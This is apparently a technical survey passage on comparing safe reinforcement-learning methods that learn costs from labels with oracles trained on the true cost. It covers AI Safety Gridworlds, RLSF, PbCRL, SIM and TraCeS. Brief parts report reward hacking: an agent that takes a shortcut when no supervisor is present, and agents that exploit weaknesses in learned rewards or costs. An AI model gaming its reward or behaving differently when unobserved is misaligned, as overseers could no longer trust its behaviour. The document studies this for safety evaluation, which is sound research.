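Training without a safety signal and evaluating with it predates Safety Gym. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced tasks on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. Each task has a reward function $R$, which the agent receives, and a performance function $R^*$, which is hidden from the agent and measures what the designer actually wants. The paper calls a task a robustness problem if the two functions are identical and a specification problem if they differ.

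In one specification problem, a box blocks the way to a goal. The reward $R$ gives the agent 50 for reaching the goal and deducts 1 per step. The hidden function $R^*$ also deducts 10 if the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it cannot be retrieved. In Gallego's version, the direct route scores 45 on $R$ and 35 on $R^*$, while a slightly longer route that leaves the box movable scores 43 on both. An agent trained on $R$ should therefore prefer the direct route by 2 points, while an oracle trained on $R^*$ should prefer the longer route by 8.

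Leike and colleagues acknowledge that judging an agent by a function it never observes can seem unfair. They argue that this situation is likely to arise in real safety-critical systems, and that algorithms can find the right behaviour even when the initial reward is wrong. Researchers still use this design. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an average observed reward of 25.80 and an average hidden reward of 12.30 on a task where the observed reward penalises a shortcut only when a supervisor is present.

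The performance function combines task success and safety in one number, so, as Leike and colleagues note, an agent that does nothing can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. Safety Gym reports return and cost separately, so an evaluator can tell an unsafe agent from an unsuccessful one. Ray and colleagues proposed using Safety Gym's environments to study whether agents can learn to satisfy "implicitly-specified safety requirements" from human data. In such a study, only the oracle would train on the built-in cost.

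### The kinds of oracle in use

| Oracle | Safety information it trains on | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian on the true cost | The true cost of each step and the budget | The effect of the learned cost, if the tested method also uses PPO-Lagrangian |
| Explicit safety reward | The true cost, subtracted from the task reward at a fixed weight | The effect of an exact safety signal at one price, without a budget |
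| The tested algorithm with the true cost | The true cost in place of the learned one | The effect of the learned cost on that algorithm |
| A learner with privileged quantities | Exact measurements, such as the distance to an obstacle | The value of exact and detailed measurements over estimates |

PPO-Lagrangian is the usual choice of oracle. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) calls it an "oracle upper bound" for its method, PbCRL. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses it as a reference for its method, RLSF. Both methods learn a cost from feedback and then train a policy with a Lagrange multiplier, so their policy training is similar to the oracle's.

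An explicit safety reward is the fixed penalty used in the earlier comparisons. The fixed-penalty agent of Tomilin and colleagues had a perfect safety signal when it exceeded the budget on Point Goal, but its penalty weight was wrong for that budget. This kind of oracle suits tests of a method that learns a single reward that includes safety. For a method with a budget, the experimenter would have to try several penalty weights and compare agents with similar true costs.

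Using the tested algorithm as the oracle, but training it on the true cost, keeps differences between learners out of the comparison. Chirra and colleagues include two oracles trained on the true cost, PPO-Lagrangian and the imitation algorithm of Hoang and colleagues. On Point Push, with a budget of 35, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 6.00 at a cost of 26.08, and the imitation algorithm had a return of 10.84 at a cost of 26.96. Errors in a learned cost can't explain the 4.84 difference in return, because neither oracle used one. Differences like this would also affect a comparison between one learner with a learned cost and a different learner with the true cost.

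Privileged quantities can make an oracle stronger still. In one *ShieldVLA* task (Tayal and Nambi, 2026), a simulated car steers around obstacles using images from above. The oracle trains its safety model on the exact distance to the obstacles, while the tested method estimates danger from images. Distance distinguishes a near miss from a pass at a safe distance, which a cost of 0 or 1 cannot do. The gap between the oracle and the tested method therefore reflects the detail of the signal as well as its accuracy. If an oracle also received the distance while acting, the gap would include the benefit of better sensors.

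### Why a perfect oracle is an upper bound

Suppose the oracle and the tested method choose from the same set of policies, and the tested method produces a policy $\pi_L$ whose expected true cost is within the budget $d$. Then $J_r(\pi_L) \le V^*(d)$, where $V^*(d)$ is the maximum return among policies that meet this budget. A perfect oracle attains this maximum, so no policy within the budget can have a higher return, however it was learned.

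The oracle's return is an upper bound on a tested policy's return only under several conditions. One is that the tested policy is feasible under the true cost, because the oracle is chosen from feasible policies. In experiments by Li and colleagues, for instance, one baseline beat the oracle's return on a Goal task only by exceeding the budget.

The budgets must also match, because a method trained with a larger budget could beat a perfect oracle trained with a smaller one. Two budgets of 25 can still differ, because a learned cost may have a different scale than the true cost. Li and colleagues avoid a numerical budget on the learned cost by setting its threshold to zero and using labels that indicate whether an episode satisfies the true limit.

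The oracle must have at least as wide a choice of policies as the tested method. If the oracle acts only on the latest camera image while the tested agent also uses earlier ones, the tested agent may avoid a hazard that is no longer in view. The oracle's best return would then not bound the tested agent's. If the oracle has better observations than the tested agent, the bound holds, but the tested agent may be unable to reach it even with a perfect learned cost.

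Finally, the oracle must solve its training problem exactly. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that replacing the constraint with the right multiplier loses no return in principle. The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs and at least one policy whose cost is strictly below the budget. Costs are never negative, so no policy can be below a budget of zero, and the theorem doesn't cover tasks that forbid every unsafe step. Seven of the eleven benchmark tasks in the main results of Chirra and colleagues are of this kind.

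The theorem also assumes that the learner can find the best policy for each multiplier, which PPO cannot guarantee. A neural network may not even be able to represent that policy. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting error. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within $\epsilon$ in every state, the distribution of visited states and actions changes by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For rewards between −1 and 1, the discounted return then changes by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, this bound is 10, compared with a largest possible return of 100. Actual losses may be much smaller.

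A real oracle that meets the budget therefore gives only a lower bound on $V^*(d)$, like any other trained agent.

### Splitting the gap

An observed gap combines errors in the learned cost with failures of training. Let $\pi_O$ be the oracle's trained policy and $\hat{\pi}$ the best policy under the learned cost, which perfect training would find. The gap in return is

$$J_r(\pi_O) - J_r(\pi_L) = \underbrace{V^*(d) - J_r(\hat{\pi})}_{\text{error in the learned cost}} + \underbrace{J_r(\hat{\pi}) - J_r(\pi_L)}_{\text{tested method's training loss}} - \underbrace{V^*(d) - J_r(\pi_O)}_{\text{oracle's training loss}},$$

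where each bracketed difference is a single term. Suppose the best feasible return is 30, and the best policy under the learned cost is feasible and earns 28. The tested agent reaches 26 and the oracle only 24. The gap is then $2 + 2 - 6 = -2$. The learned cost is imperfect, and the tested agent still beats the oracle because the oracle trained badly.

An agent trained on a learned signal can outperform the oracle because the most accurate signal is not always the easiest to learn from. Christiano and colleagues aimed to do nearly as well as training on the true reward, but on some tasks their agents did better. They suggest that human feedback can produce a better-shaped reward, one that gives more useful guidance along the way. A learned cost might likewise rise as a robot approaches a hazard, while the true cost stays at 0 until the robot enters it.

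Li and colleagues provide some evidence that the form of a learned cost affects training. They add a term that encourages the learned cost to vary more between episodes. Without this term, the return on their Goal task fell from 23.4 to 20.7, while the true cost hardly changed (18.5 to 18.4).

The first term of the split can also be negative. If the learned cost misses some hazards, $\hat{\pi}$ may achieve a return above $V^*(d)$ by exceeding the true budget. Reporting only the gap in return would make this error look like an advantage.

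Experimenters cannot observe $V^*(d)$ or $\hat{\pi}$ directly, but extra runs can narrow down the terms. Training a second oracle with a different learner helps detect a weak oracle. On Point Push, the imitation algorithm's higher return suggests that PPO-Lagrangian's training loss was at least 4.84, since both policies were within the budget.

Another useful test is to freeze the learned cost and train a new agent on it, with the same algorithm and settings as the oracle. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost with the Point robot and used it to train Doggo on the Goal task. With three seeds and a budget of 40, the agent trained on the transferred cost had a return of 1.20 and a true cost of 37.31, while the oracle had a return of 1.45 and a true cost of 40.86. The design is good, but the result is weak evidence for the learned cost because both Doggo agents had probably learned very little.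 The Point robot's oracle earned a return of 26.16 on its version of the task.

If the test environment differs from the training environment, part of the gap may come from that change. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) separates a similar effect in reward models, which predict human preferences between pieces of text. A model trained on imperfect labels in one domain was 5.45 points less accurate in a new domain than a model trained on correct labels in that new domain. Using a third model, trained on correct labels in the original domain, the paper attributes only 0.23 points to the imperfect labels and the other 5.22 to the change of domain. In constrained reinforcement learning, the equivalent of this third model is an oracle trained on the true cost in the original environment and tested in the new one.

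### How cost errors become violations

For a cost of 0 or 1, an error is either a missed unsafe step or a false alarm on a safe one. If $M(\pi)$ and $F(\pi)$ are the expected numbers of misses and false alarms per episode, the true cost is

$$J_c(\pi) = J_{\hat{c}}(\pi) + M(\pi) - F(\pi),$$

where $J_{\hat{c}}$ is the cost according to the learned function. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, and the learned cost misses danger on 1% of them and has no false alarms. The misses hide 10 units of cost. A policy that exactly meets a budget of 25 on the learned cost therefore has a true cost of 35, which is 40% over.

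The 1% is a share of all steps. The learned cost detects 25 of the 35 unsafe steps and misses 10 (29%). Because most steps are safe, a learned cost can be 99% accurate overall and still detect danger poorly. If it missed only 1% of the unsafe steps, the true cost would be about 25.3.

False alarms have the opposite effect. If 1% of steps are false alarms and there are no misses, the false alarms use 10 units of the budget and leave 15 for true cost. In the earlier three-policy example, the best possible return then falls from 25.83 to 21.25. Misses and false alarms can also cancel out, so a true cost close to the budget doesn't prove that the learned cost is accurate.

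The number of misses depends on the policy. An agent that maximises reward under a learned cost will tend to find places where the reward is high and the learned cost is wrongly low. The error rate that matters is therefore the one on the final policy's episodes, which can be much higher than the rate on old data. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback throughout training helped prevent their agent from exploiting weaknesses in its learned reward.

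The type of label affects whether a learned cost is more likely to overestimate or underestimate the true cost. In RLSF, an evaluator marks a stretch of an episode as unsafe if it contains any unsafe step, so safe steps that often occur near unsafe ones can look unsafe too. Chirra and colleagues prove that the resulting cost never underestimates the true cost if the labels are correct, the feedback covers every state and the model fits it perfectly. Li and colleagues identify the opposite risk in a standard preference model, which can rank episodes correctly but underestimate the average cost when a few episodes have very high costs.

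Gallego tested the effect of false alarms by adding warnings to safe steps in five gridworlds. When half of the safe steps produced a warning, hidden performance fell by 15% on average, but on the absent-supervisor task it fell from 41 to 17. The experiment did not remove any real warnings, so it does not show how the agents would perform when real dangers trigger no warning.

### How to run a fair comparison

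1. Use the same base learner, network size, observations and budget for both methods, and change only the source of the cost.
2. Allow the same number of tuning runs for each method. Choose the oracle's settings by the highest return within the true budget. Choose the tested method's settings without the true cost, because tuning on it would reveal part of the signal that the method is supposed to lack.
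3. Train both for the same number of environment steps, and include any steps used to collect data for the learned cost.
4. Use the same number of seeds, at least five, and keep every run, including the failures.
5. Evaluate both final policies on the same set of starting layouts, and measure the true cost for both.
6. Report the mean return and mean true cost together, with confidence intervals for both methods and for the differences between them.

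Chirra and colleagues depart from the fourth step. They report the best run for each oracle and the mean of six runs for their own method, because they want to match the oracle rather than surpass it. This sets a demanding target, but it doesn't accurately measure the gap between the method and the oracle. If six runs vary around a mean of 20 with a standard deviation of 4, the best will be about 25 on average. A method exactly as good as the oracle would then appear to fall short of it by about 5.

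Tayal and Nambi start all their methods from the same pretrained policy and give them equal numbers of interactions and updates, but they report repeated training runs only for their own method, so readers cannot tell how much the oracle's result would vary between runs. Li and colleagues provide a better basis for comparison by reporting the mean return and true cost over five seeds for every method.

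Training the oracle at several budgets also helps explain gaps in return. Suppose the tested agent has a return of 20 and a true cost of 15 under a budget of 25, and the oracle matches the best returns in the three-policy example. At the same budget, the oracle's return is 5.83 higher than the agent's. At a cost of 15, the oracle's return is 21.25, so only 1.25 of the gap comes from worse performance at the same level of safety, and the other 4.58 comes from unused budget. Correcting the learned cost's scale could reduce the 4.58, but reducing the 1.25 requires a better policy.

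### Two ways to summarise the gap

The simplest summary is the share of the oracle's return. Another is the share of the gap between a baseline and the oracle that the tested method closes. If $\pi_B$ is the baseline's policy, these are

$$S_{\text{oracle}} = \frac{J_r(\pi_L)}{J_r(\pi_O)}, \qquad S_{\text{gap}} = \frac{J_r(\pi_L) - J_r(\pi_B)}{J_r(\pi_O) - J_r(\pi_B)}.$$

The second formula has the same form as "performance gap recovered", a measure that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023 for language models trained on a weaker model's labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) calls its reference point a "strong ceiling", a model trained on the correct labels.

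In the car task from Tayal and Nambi, success means reaching the goal without any safety violation. The success rate was 0.08 for an unconstrained agent, 0.32 for the tested method and 0.38 for the oracle. Using success rate instead of return, the tested method achieves $0.32/0.38 = 84\%$ of the oracle's score and closes $(0.32 - 0.08)/(0.38 - 0.08) = 80\%$ of the gap between the unconstrained agent and the oracle.

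The share of the oracle's return that the tested agent earns depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Suppose the agent earns 10 and the oracle 20, a share of 50%. If the designer adds 0.1 to the reward at every step of a 1,000-step episode, the returns become 110 and 120 and the share rises to 92%, although neither agent's behavior has changed. A weak oracle also inflates the share. The two Doggo agents give a share of 83%, even though their returns are only 1.20 and 1.45.

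The share of the gap closed depends on the choice of baseline, though not on adding a constant to all scores. A constrained baseline, SafeVLA, had a success rate of 0.22 on the car task. Measured from that baseline, the tested method closes 63% of the gap instead of 80%. The share is also unstable when the baseline is close to the oracle. With returns of 9 for the baseline, 9.5 for the tested method and 10 for the oracle, the share is 50%. If the oracle's measured return were 9.6, the share would be 83%.

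The formula isn't meaningful when the baseline outperforms the oracle. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the measure as invalid in such cases, including one where the weak model's accuracy was 0.894 and the ceiling's was 0.891. In constrained reinforcement learning, an unconstrained agent will usually cause this problem if the score is return, because it can get a higher return by ignoring safety. A feasible method with the same information as the tested one is a better baseline.

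Neither share includes the true cost, so an experimenter should calculate them only after checking that the policies are feasible. Both shares also need confidence intervals. Tayal and Nambi used 200 evaluation episodes, so success rates of 0.32 and 0.38 each have a standard error of about 0.03. The difference of 0.06 is only about 1.3 times its standard error, which doesn't include variation between training runs.

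## Measuring the gap when costs are learned from human judgments

A person watching a simulated robot can often tell whether it behaved safely, or which of two episodes was safer, without being able to write a cost function. RLSF and PbCRL learn a cost from judgments like these. Comparisons with PPO-Lagrangian on the true cost show two typical errors. The learned cost can be too high, which makes the agent too cautious, so it gives up return and leaves much of its budget unused. It can also be too low, which lets the agent earn a high return by exceeding the true budget.

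### How RLSF learns a cost from labelled segments

RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback) alternates between collecting labels and training. The agent runs some episodes with its current policy, and an evaluator watches those that contain enough unfamiliar states. The evaluator labels each segment of $k$ steps unsafe if any step in it is unsafe, and safe otherwise. A segment can be a single step or an entire episode. Longer segments need fewer labels but give less information about which steps were dangerous.

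Let $p_t$ be the model's estimate of the probability that step $t$ is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so the probability that it is safe is the product $P = \prod_t p_t$. The usual way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which adds a loss of $-\log P$ for each safe segment and $-\log(1-P)$ for each unsafe one.

Chirra and colleagues found that the loss for unsafe segments doesn't work when segments are long. Even if the model gives every step a probability $p_t$ of 0.9 of being safe, the product $P$ over 500 steps is about $10^{-23}$. The gradient of $-\log(1-P)$ with respect to each $\log p_t$ is $P/(1-P)$, which is practically zero, so the model learns almost nothing from the unsafe label. When $P$ is close to 1, the same gradient becomes enormous. In a short test of the exact loss, the gradients soon vanished or exploded.

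RLSF therefore replaces $1-P$ with $\prod_t (1-p_t)$. With $y=1$ for a safe segment and $y=0$ for an unsafe one, the surrogate loss is

$$L_{\text{sur}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y\sum_t \log p_t + (1-y)\sum_t \log(1-p_t)\Big].$$

In effect, every step takes the label of its segment, and the model learns to classify single steps. Unsafe steps always get the right label, but safe steps get the wrong one whenever they share a segment with an unsafe step. With enough data, as Chirra and colleagues show, the best estimate for a given state and action is

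$$p^* = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

where $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ count how often the pair occurs in safe and unsafe segments. RLSF assigns a cost of 1 if $p^*$ is below one half and 0 otherwise.

This rule explains why RLSF tends to overestimate cost. Suppose every episode starts with 20 harmless steps in the same area, the evaluator labels whole episodes, and 80% of them contain some danger later. The harmless steps then have $p^* = 0.2$, so RLSF gives each of them a cost of 1. They use 20 of the 25 units in the budget before the robot comes near a hazard. Labeling each step separately would remove the error.

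Chirra and colleagues suggest that overestimates also tend to persist. The agent avoids places where the learned cost is too high, so the evaluator never sees it there and cannot correct the mistake. The agent keeps visiting places where the learned cost is too low, so new labels correct those errors.

### RLSF compared with PPO-Lagrangian

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 benchmark tasks and report that it came within about 80% of the oracle's performance on seven of them. The table gives five of the results. For tasks with a budget of zero, it shows the share of unsafe steps instead of the episodic cost.

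| Task | Budget | Oracle: return, safety | RLSF: return, safety | Share of oracle's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 40 | 26.16, cost 34.19 | 24.65, cost 35.08 | 94% |
| Point Push | 35 | 6.00, cost 26.08 | 2.68, cost 30.51 | 45% |
| Walker2d | 0 | 2,947, 0.16% unsafe | 2,783, 0.05% unsafe | 94% |
| Car Circle | 0 | 14.34, 0.84% unsafe | 9.37, 0.54% unsafe | 65% |
| Blocked Swimmer | 0 | 22.62, 3.91% unsafe | 16.09, 0.01% unsafe | 71% |

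The oracle's figures come from its best seed, while RLSF's are means over six seeds, so the gap between typical runs is probably smaller than the gap in the table.

The evaluator labelled single steps in Point Goal and Point Push, and whole episodes in the other three tasks. Finer labels did not always mean a smaller gap. Walker2d, a two-legged robot with a speed limit, reached 94% of the oracle's return with one label per episode, while Point Push reached only 45% with a label on every step. Coarse labels can't explain the gap in Point Push, so either the cost model fitted the labels badly or the policy trained badly.

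On Car Circle, where a wheeled robot earns reward for circling but must stay between two boundaries, overestimation of the cost does seem to be the problem. Chirra and colleagues added a constant $\delta$ to the budget to offset it, and performance improved as $\delta$ grew. But if $\delta$ is larger than the overestimate, the policy can exceed the true budget, and measuring the overestimate requires the true cost.

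In Blocked Swimmer, unusually, RLSF was safer than the oracle. A three-part robot earns reward for swimming to the right, but every step beyond a certain line has a cost of 1. The oracle spent 3.91% of its steps over the line, or about 39 of the 1,000 in an episode, even though its cost budget was zero. RLSF spent about one step over it in every ten episodes. One likely reason is that positions just short of the line occur mostly in unsafe episodes, so the learned cost covers them too and creates a safety margin.

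This oracle was infeasible, so its return of 22.62 is not an upper bound. SIM, the imitation algorithm from Hoang and colleagues, is a better reference here. Given the true cost, SIM had a return of 21.05 and the same tiny share of unsafe steps as RLSF. RLSF therefore reached 76% of a feasible oracle's return.

A learned cost can also work for a different robot. Besides the Doggo Goal experiment, which was uninformative because both agents had learned so little, Chirra and colleagues transferred a cost from Point to Doggo on the Circle task. They trained the cost model only on features of the task, such as the distance to boundaries, and not on the robot's own speed and acceleration. Doggo earned 2.00 with 0.18% unsafe steps under the transferred cost, and 2.69 with 0.63% unsafe steps under the true cost. The agent with the transferred cost was again more cautious and earned less, though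 with three seeds the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Why preference models can underestimate cost

PbCRL (Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning) uses comparisons. The evaluator says which of two episodes was safer and whether each stayed within the safety limit. The standard way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If $\hat{C}(\tau)$ is the learned cost of episode $\tau$, then

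$$\Pr(\tau_1 \text{ safer than } \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\hat{C}(\tau_2)-\hat{C}(\tau_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Li and colleagues treat the safety label as a comparison with an imaginary episode at the limit, whose learned cost is 0. The probability that an episode is unsafe is then $\sigma(\hat{C}(\tau))$. A perfect model gives positive costs to unsafe episodes and negative or zero costs to safe ones.

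The constraint applies to average cost, so ranking and classifying episodes correctly is not enough. True costs are often heavy-tailed, with a few episodes having far higher costs than the rest. A robot that hits one obstacle is likely to be near others, so one violation tends to lead to more. A comparison records which of two episodes was worse but not by how much, and Li and colleagues find that the standard model tends to learn a roughly symmetric distribution without the long tail.

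Suppose the true budget is 20, and seven episodes in ten have a cost of 10 and three have a cost of 60.

| | True cost | Learned cost, standard model | Learned cost, dead zone of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven safe episodes | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| Three unsafe episodes | 60 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 25 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Budget | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The standard model ranks and classifies all ten episodes correctly. But its average is below 0, so the Lagrange multiplier falls even though the policy exceeds the true budget by 5.

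PbCRL corrects this with a dead zone, a margin $\delta$ above the threshold. It models the probability that an episode is unsafe as $\sigma(\hat{C}(\tau)-\delta)$, so training pushes the learned cost of unsafe episodes past $\delta$ rather than past 0. In the example, this raises their cost from 2 to 3, which makes the average positive, so the multiplier rises as it should.

Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, the dead zone gives every unsafe episode a higher learned cost than the standard loss does. The proof shows that the correction goes in the right direction, but not that it is the right size. On the Goal task, with a budget of 20, the size mattered a great deal:

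| Dead zone $\delta$ | Return | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard model) | 24.55 | 28.05 |
| 0.1 | 24.79 | 27.46 |
| 1 | 23.41 | 18.50 |
| 2 | 22.51 | 16.49 |

They favour $\delta = 1$ because it brought the learned costs closest to the distribution of true costs, a comparison that is impossible in an application without a true cost. A later stage of PbCRL, which needs only labels, adjusts $\delta$ as the policy trains so that the share of episodes the cost model predicts to be unsafe matches the share the evaluator labels unsafe. This stage also retrains the cost model on new labels. Without it, the true cost on Goal was 22.70 instead of 18.50.

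### Timid policies and policies over budget

Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with RLSF, PPO-BT and the oracle, PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-BT uses the standard Bradley–Terry model without a dead zone. The table gives mean return and mean true cost over five seeds for four of their six robot tasks.

| Task (budget) | Oracle | PbCRL | PPO-BT | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 23.50, cost 20.70 | 23.41, cost 18.50 | 24.26, cost 26.97 | 5.78, cost 8.20 |
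| Push (35) | 4.77, cost 36.17 | 3.20, cost 34.86 | 4.09, cost 41.85 | 1.07, cost 20.05 |
| Button (40) | 8.96, cost 38.25 | 8.73, cost 37.51 | 9.01, cost 50.78 | −2.01, cost 4.26 |
| Walker2d (5) | 3,057, cost 4.88 | 2,659, cost 4.62 | 2,807, cost 4.91 | 2,415, cost 3.66 |

RLSF's results on Goal are typical of an overestimated cost. RLSF used less than half the budget and earned a quarter of the oracle's return. At the end of training, its learned cost was 89.52 per episode, while its true cost was 8.20. The learned cost counts the steps that RLSF classifies as unsafe, so there were about 81 more false alarms than misses per episode. The learned cost was still more than four times the budget, so the multiplier would have kept pushing the agent to be more cautious even though its true cost was already within the budget.

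PPO-BT made the opposite error. Its learned cost on Goal was 0.12, almost exactly at its learned budget of 0, but its true cost exceeded the true budget by nearly 7. Training therefore looked successful when judged by the learned cost alone. Logging both costs, as Li and colleagues did, is a simple way to see which error a method makes.

PPO-BT's return on Goal was 0.76 higher than the oracle's, but this doesn't show that it beat the oracle, because PPO-BT in effect had a budget of 27. A fair comparison would train the oracle at that budget too. On Push, PPO-BT was worse than the oracle, with both a lower return and a higher cost. The oracle was slightly over budget on Goal and Push, by less than the variation between seeds.

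As a possible fix, Li and colleagues lowered PPO-BT's training budget to 18, 15 and 10 on Goal. They found that the true cost fell, but the balance of return and cost was worse than PbCRL's. They also point out that in a real application the safety limit may exist only implicitly in people's labels, so there would be no explicit budget to lower.

The dead zone does not always help. On Walker2d, PPO-BT met the budget without it and earned a higher return than PbCRL. A cost model's accuracy at classifying episodes is also a poor predictor of which method will be safe. On Button, PPO-BT's cost model was 82% accurate and PbCRL's was 80%, yet PPO-BT finished almost 11 over budget and PbCRL finished 2.5 under.

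PbCRL's share of the oracle's return ranged from almost 100% on Goal to 67% on Push. When Li and colleagues gave every task a budget of 20 in a second experiment, its share on Push rose to 98%, though PbCRL slightly exceeded the budget there, and its share on Button fell from 97% to 68%. Neither share is precise, because returns were so low at this budget (1.81 for the oracle on Push and 2.62 on Button). Still, these changes are a reason not to describe a method as reaching a fixed percentage of the oracle's return.

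### Why RLSF does well in one paper and badly in another

On Point Goal, RLSF earned 94% of the oracle's return in the tests of Chirra and colleagues and 25% in those of Li and colleagues. Each paper compares RLSF with its own oracle, so a difference in how well PPO-Lagrangian trained can't explain much of the discrepancy. The budgets, the code and the labels are all possible explanations.

The budget on Goal was 40 in the first paper and 20 in the second. The smaller budget probably hurt RLSF, because the same number of false alarms uses up a larger fraction of it. But the oracle still earned 23.50 at the lower budget, so a good return was still possible. Push is a better test because both papers used a budget of 35. RLSF's share there still fell from 45% in the first paper to 22% in the second.

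A programming error is a less likely cause, because Li and colleagues ran RLSF with the code its developers released, although they may have chosen different settings.

The labels probably matter most. For Goal and Push, Chirra and colleagues labelled every step because contact with small obstacles is brief and hard to locate within a long segment. On Point Goal, the evaluator labelled an average of 7,892 episodes of 1,000 steps, or nearly 8 million steps. Li and colleagues limited every method to 20,000 queries, which would cover only 20 episodes at one query per step. They attribute RLSF's low return to labels on long segments, up to whole episodes. Chirra and colleagues had already found that lengthening the segments on Point Goal increased the overestimate and significantly reduced performance.

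Both results are therefore plausible given the labels each paper used. RLSF can almost match the oracle on Goal if someone labels every step, but it becomes overly conservative when the labels are coarse.

A third comparison shows a similar but less consistent pattern. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) tested RLSF with a budget of 25 and sparse labels on episodes or parts of them. RLSF earned 90% of PPO-Lagrangian's return at a cost of only 1.6 on the easier version of Point Circle, and 67% at a cost of 5.8 on Ant. On Hopper and Walker2d, however, its return was higher than PPO-Lagrangian's. On one version of Car Circle, its average cost was 33.8 with a standard deviation of 41.7, so some runs must have been far over budget. The proof that RLSF never underestimates cost assumes a perfect fit and complete coverage, and real training runs don't always meet those conditions.

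### Accepting or rejecting whole episodes

SIM uses labels without learning a cost for each step. Hoang and colleagues call an episode good if its return is above one threshold and its cost is within the budget, and bad if its return is below another threshold or its cost is over the budget. A classifier learns to recognise behaviour from bad episodes, and the policy is trained to move away from that behaviour and towards the behaviour in good episodes.

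To test SIM with an unknown cost, Hoang and colleagues gave it only a label for each episode that exceeded the budget, while PPO-Lagrangian still received the full cost. On Point Goal and Car Push, SIM learned safe policies with competitive returns. The paper shows these results only as learning curves, so the gap is hard to quantify.

Knowing the cost also helps SIM indirectly. In the main experiments, SIM started from a policy trained with PPO-Lagrangian, which already produced many safe episodes to imitate. In the test with an unknown cost, it had to start from a policy trained on reward alone.

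Chirra and colleagues got much worse results from SIM without the true cost, although they gave it a label for every episode:

| Task (budget) | SIM with the true cost, best seed | SIM with labels only, mean of six seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal (40) | 26.10, cost 31.83 | 10.86, cost 52.76 |
| Car Push (35) | 2.68, cost 20.95 | 1.56, cost 36.55 |

On Point Goal, SIM lost more than half its return and exceeded the budget. A different starting policy could explain why the two papers disagree. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that SIM fails if the agent rarely produces a good episode. When they started six runs on Point Push from random policies, one never reached a high return.

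TraCeS also learns from accepted and rejected episodes, but it calculates a cost for every step. A neural network reads the episode in order and estimates how much each step reduces the probability that the episode is still acceptable. If a step lowers that probability from 0.8 to 0.4, it multiplies the probability by 0.5, so its learned cost is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Low and colleagues fit the exact likelihood that RLSF avoids, and keep the calculation stable by adding logarithms and capping each step's contribution.

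TraCeS receives neither the cost nor the budget, so the experimenter chooses what share of episodes should be acceptable, which was 90% in the main tests. TraCeS kept the average true cost below 25 on all eight tasks in the main comparison and earned between 79% and 99% of PPO-Lagrangian's return on seven of them. On the eighth, Hopper, it earned more, but the oracle had exceeded the budget.

Part of this gap may come from TraCeS's stricter requirement rather than from errors in its learned cost. TraCeS aims to keep the cost below 25 in 90% of episodes, whereas PPO-Lagrangian only has to keep the average cost below 25. Training the oracle to meet the same 90% requirement using the true cost would give a closer comparison.

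### Simulated labels and human labels

The main limitation of this evidence is that no human provided the labels in any of these comparisons with an oracle. A program calculated them from the true cost, without mistakes. For PbCRL on Goal, the program had to distinguish an episode with 20 unsafe steps from one with 21. A person watching 1,000 steps could hardly do that, and less precise labels would make PbCRL's estimate of the budget less precise.

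The true cost may also have helped PbCRL through the episodes chosen for labelling. Li and colleagues took most of them from a PPO-Lagrangian agent trained on the true cost. Such an agent probably produces many episodes near the safety limit, where labels are most useful. Someone without a cost function could not train this agent.

Real evaluators also want different things. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) simulates users who disagree about the task, such as how fast a robot should run, but want to avoid the same dangers. Its method learns a set of skills from the users' choices and combines them to do a new task. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the oracle scores 1, the method's two versions averaged 0.93 and 0.92 over six tasks. They incurred 3% and 2% of the safety cost of an agent trained on reward alone.

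A second method in the same study learned from choices that depended only on safety, and it averaged 1.04. Without the task where it scored 1.34, the average over the other five is still 0.98. This suggests that learning from comparisons loses little return by itself, and that more of the gap comes from separating safety from the users' other wishes. The methods use different learning algorithms, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of that separation.

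Lin and Brown imitated human error by reversing some labels at random. The agents' costs rose while their returns hardly changed. This failure would be easy to miss in practice because the agent would still appear to be doing its job well. Li and colleagues measured how far the learned costs were from the true distribution as they added errors on Goal. The distance for PbCRL rose from 16.8 with no errors to 36.8 with 10% and 82.8 with 30%. PPO-BT was slightly better at 30%, with a distance of 79.6. They did not report how the resulting policies behaved. Random reversals are also easier to correct than many human mistakes, which tend to be systematic. If people consistently overlook short contacts, collecting more labels won't average the error out.

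Low and colleagues ran a small study in which a person judged whether HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, fell within 150 steps. With only 100 labelled episodes per seed, TraCeS had a higher share of episodes without a violation than RLSF or a simpler method that also had no access to the cost and budget. This is encouraging, but judging a fall is much simpler than estimating time spent in hazards. The reported comparison is also among learned-cost methods, so it doesn't measure their distance from an oracle.

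Li and colleagues also ran a preliminary test with human judgments, training a small language model on an existing set of people's choices between pairs of responses. Another AI model preferred PbCRL's responses for harmlessness in 82.1% of comparisons, against 76.5% for the standard preference method and 54.2% for RLSF. But there is no true cost for harm in text, so no oracle can train on it.

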